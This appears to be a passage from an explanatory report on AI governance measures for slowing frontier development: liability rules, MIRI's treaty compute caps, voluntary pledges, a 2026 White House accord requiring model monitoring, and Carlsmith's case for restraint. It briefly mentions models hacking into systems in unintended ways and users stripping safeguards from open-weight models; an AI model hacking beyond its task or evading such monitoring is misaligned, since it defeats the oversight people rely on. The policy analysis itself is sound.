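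The result depends on what the country thinks of its rival. If it values a future led by the rival at only 1, and a shared future at 5.5, holding back is worth 4.95 and it rushes in either case. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush too. The stag hunt fits superintelligence better than everyday products. A company that sells a slower coding agent loses customers to faster ones without averting a catastrophe that would have hurt it more.

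### Liability with exemptions for limited systems

Aguirre would change developers' incentives through strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. The law already treats explosives and some other hazardous materials this way. Strict liability would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and it would be joint and several, so all the companies responsible for a system would be liable and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Personal liability matters most at companies too small to pay for the damage they cause.

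A developer could return to ordinary liability, which normally requires proof of fault, by showing that its system qualifies for a "safe harbor". There are several ways to qualify:

- *Small.* The system uses at least ten times less computation than Aguirre's caps allow, which means at most 10²⁶ operations for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in use.
- *Weak.* It performs below human experts at the tasks it is meant for.
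- *Narrow.* It has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
- *Passive.* It can do very little without a person's direct involvement, even after modest modification.
- *Guaranteed.* Its developer can prove that it is safe, or a risk analysis finds negligible expected harm.

A developer only has to supply credible estimates of computation to qualify as small. The other exemptions require a safety case (a documented argument) approved by an agency or accredited auditor.

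Under these rules, developers benefit from limiting an AI's computation, scope and autonomy, but not from every kind of limiter. The developer of a general agent that works behind a classifier would still face strict liability unless they could show the remaining risk was negligible. An approval gate that customers can switch off probably wouldn't make an agent passive, because switching it off is a very modest modification.

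Aguirre would start with liability mainly because it can be put in place quickly. Developers are already liable for some harm, so legislators could clarify the rules for the most dangerous systems before anyone has written detailed technical standards. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. But Aguirre concedes that lawsuits take years and that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale disasters. He would also let judges halt dangerous activities, and later require licences.

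### Treaty limits on training

A treaty could remove the option of building AI without limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust one another. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

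MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the treaty's compute limits. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a run of that size costs around a million dollars. This limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's training cap and about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. They could train existing models further with up to 10²³ operations.

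MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, so MIRI recommends a low limit on training computation, comparing this to braking early when driving through fog towards a cliff. Another reason for a low limit is that the computation needed for a given ability falls before a treaty takes effect, by about threefold each year according to an estimate MIRI cites. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in two years would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today.

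Such a low limit is harder to enforce. A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in under two weeks, based on Aguirre's figure for Nvidia's chips. The treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which would take two years to reach that total, but MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters that small.

The treaty limits the development of models but barely restricts how they are run. People could keep using models trained before it took effect, including those far above the limit, and the thresholds don't restrict how fast those models run or how many copies work together. The treaty would therefore spare today's users most of the drawbacks of limits, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

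### Voluntary commitments

Developers can also promise to limit themselves. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed the pledge in February 2026. In the two-developer example, such a pledge leaves a company earning 1 while its rival can earn 4, so it is hard to keep unless the rival makes a similar promise.

Employees of the leading companies described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July with 1,171 signatures. It says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, but it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Schulman, who proposed the leash, signed it and added that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

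Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour span on 12 September. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, profit and opposition from President Donald Trump as obstacles to slowing down.

Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes its four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The companies also promise to prevent their models from hacking into systems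 in unintended ways.

The accord covers finished models as well as development, but it doesn't set a maximum speed, forbid any particular use or require approval for any action. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a law and doesn't specify a common auditor or test method. One company could therefore hire a strict auditor and another a lenient one, and both could claim to comply.

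### What has changed since October 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by early December there were still no new laws on pacing and no real enforcement.

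Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the time to improve the model's security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue, which offsets part of the delay.

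*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests legally requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that, which gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a company will accept if its competitors must too.

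OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people and for proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each threshold. The company says its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes its argument that shared standards keep careful companies from falling behind.

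OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and using other tests alongside it. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger by itself. MIRI objects that cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity, is meaningless until someone connects it to what a model can do in the world.

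The table separates limits on finished models from measures that affect only how fast or how far development goes.

| Measure | Limits on operation | Limits on development | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aguirre's liability rules | Rewards low autonomy, narrow scope and a low compute rate | Rewards small training runs | Proposal |
| MIRI's treaty thresholds | None | Caps training runs | Proposal |
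| Anthropic's pledge to pause | None | Would have stopped development | Withdrawn |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | Asks for tools to slow development | Request |
| White House accord | Monitoring and audits, but no caps | Monitoring and audits, but no caps | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None | Postpones one model | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Temporarily bars one use of a new model | Slows work on later models | Voluntary |
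| OpenAI's intelligence thresholds | None | Caps how capable new models become | Proposal |

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's legal proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies write to their own advantage. He argues that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the cost of audits and risk assessments, while companies that build many small custom models can't. Aguirre's exemption for small systems would address much of this objection. But Axios notes that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and alter.

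### Limits that users can remove

Users can remove most limits from an open-weight model, though filtered training data and a speed limit built into the chip would be harder to undo. Aguirre therefore wants regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. An open-weight model built only to give advice might not qualify as passive under his rules, since anyone who downloads it can turn it into an agent.

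Releasing one unrestricted model can also weaken other companies' limits. A closed model's refusal to write exploits protects people only until open-weight models catch up, so the refusal's value depends on how far behind they are.

Part of the lag comes from computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computation could then match the leader's present model after

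8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months

or after 17 to 47 months across the whole range. With a quarter of the leader's computation, it would take about 16 months. The real lag can be shorter, because followers also buy more chips and can train on the leading models' answers. MIRI calls the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B "near-frontier", although each took only 4 or 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a quarter or less of what GPT-4 took.

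A lag of a year or two is still useful. Browser makers can repair a flaw within days once a restricted model has found it, so a year's head start lets them repair many flaws. A hospital that replaces its scanners every ten years gains much less.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith's main argument for restraint is that safety research takes time. If developers need three years to make the next generation of AI safe and build it in one, they fail no matter how good their research is. In such cases, he says, people who accept this danger but reject any serious slowdown are in effect saying "our plan is to die". He wants governments to at least "build the brakes", so that they can slow development if the evidence gets worse.

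Carlsmith also considers the harm of delay. He puts the average risk of death at 0.75 per cent a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by enough. That means at least 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term survival, and at least 1 percentage point for someone who cares mostly about people alive today.

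Suppose a first year of safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 17 per cent, and a fifth year cuts it from 10 to 9.5 per cent. The first year is worth waiting for on either view, but the fifth is worth waiting for only on the long-term view. Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would wait at least a few years. He criticises advocates who demand near-certainty before development resumes, because they ignore the downsides of each further year of delay.

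He is fairly pessimistic overall, but more hopeful about rules within one country than about international ones. A regulator could review each developer's safety case and keep its trade secrets from competitors, much as aviation authorities approve aircraft without building any. Companies could keep competing, and the regulator wouldn't control powerful AI itself.

### The dangers of enforcing it

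Rival countries have no such neutral regulator. If the United States had to show an international agency how its next model works, it would expect Chinese staff to pass the details home, and China would have the same worry about American staff. Any secret project would then benefit from the leaked research. A treaty that stops everyone avoids this problem but gives nobody a way to resume when the research is ready.

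Inspectors can find large data centres, but improving algorithms takes much less equipment. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would be frightening in itself. He expects that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling chips, but doubts it could do so for decades.

A treaty also needs some response to a country that expels the inspectors. Carlsmith discusses cyberattacks or military strikes on forbidden data centres, and even building approved ones where other countries could easily destroy them. The threat of attack might deter cheating, but carrying it out could start a war between great powers.

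Carlsmith's greatest concern is concentrated power. Countries might merge their AI projects into one, or a single country might use AI to gain military supremacy and force the others to stop. Whoever controlled that project or army could abuse it, even if the original purpose was safety. If democracies held back and gave up a lead, authoritarian states could use the time to catch up. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent, and giving their powers an expiry date. He points out that an unrestrained race can also concentrate power, since the winner may be a single company or government.

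A developer that slows down alone avoids most of these dangers, because it doesn't have to force others to slow down. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to work on safety, but a three-month lead gives it only three months before its rivals catch up. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint at every level, but rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical safety research and campaign only for a ban.
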